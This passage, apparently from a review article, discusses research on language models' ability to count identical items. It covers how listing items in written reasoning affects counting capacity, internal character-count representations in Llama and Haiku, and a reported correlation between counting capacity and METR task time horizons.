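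A model can also use written text to split up the input. It could divide 40 items into four groups of ten, write down each group's count, and add the four numbers, so that it never has to count beyond ten at once. Shan and colleagues cite work by Hasani and others (2026) on how models combine partial counts when the input is already divided. If it isn't, the model has to find the boundaries between groups itself. One of Dai and Fan's open models recounted sequences in groups when it reasoned, and often ran out of space before it finished. Its capacity was 40% lower than without reasoning.

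Dai and Fan got a very different result from Shan and colleagues. In 77 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, the median change in capacity was zero when it was switched on, although the models wrote a median of 224 times as many tokens.

The kind of item likely explains the difference. City records differ from one another, so a model that has written down one city can find its place in the passage and go on to the next. In a row of identical letters, a note such as "30 so far" doesn't show which letter was the 30th. Writing "1: a, 2: a, 3: a" doesn't help unless the model knows when to stop, which again requires keeping its place. Even the two models that Dai and Fan asked simply to copy such a sequence did so correctly only up to a few hundred items.

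Reasoning helps only if the model uses it to list the items. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason from the outputs of a stronger model, made the same mistakes on odd lengths as the ordinary Qwen models and scored lower than Qwen2.5-32B.

### Counting and reasoning ability

The experiments give little support for the common claim that miscounting letters shows language models can't reason. The same model can miscount ten "apple"s but count them correctly when commas separate them, and a model that gets 30% of lists right can get nearly all of them right after writing the items down. But a correct total after a written list doesn't show that the model could have counted the items without writing them down.

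A precise internal count in one task does not mean that the model can report it in another. Llama-3.1-8B represents the character count well enough to break lines, but its accuracy was close to chance in Datta and colleagues' letter-counting tests. The two tasks need different quantities, so this comparison is at most suggestive. A closer test would be to stop Llama in the middle of a wrapped line, ask how many characters the line has so far, and compare its answer with a probe's estimate.

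Haiku may be able to use its line counter to answer some questions, since "@@" also misled the model when it had to say which of two texts was shorter. But that question requires only a comparison, and a model could answer it correctly without being able to give the length of either text as a number.

Dai and Fan suggest that counting identical items measures a more general ability to keep track of a task when no single part of the text records its state. They compared models' counting capacity with their time horizons, which the organisation METR uses to measure how long a task a model can complete. Among 24 models, those that counted further also tended to manage longer tasks, even after accounting for general ability (a partial correlation of 0.74). Dai and Fan found this link by screening 66 benchmarks, and it held after they corrected for the number of comparisons. However, they could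 not establish that counting capacity improves predictions of time horizons for models from other companies.

They also asked models to follow four objects through a series of swaps. With reasoning, a typical model could follow 4.6 times as many swaps, but its counting capacity hardly changed. The text names the objects in each swap, so the model can reread it and work out where everything is. Most long tasks leave a similar written record, so an agent that can reread its notes may do well on them even if it loses count after 90 identical letters.
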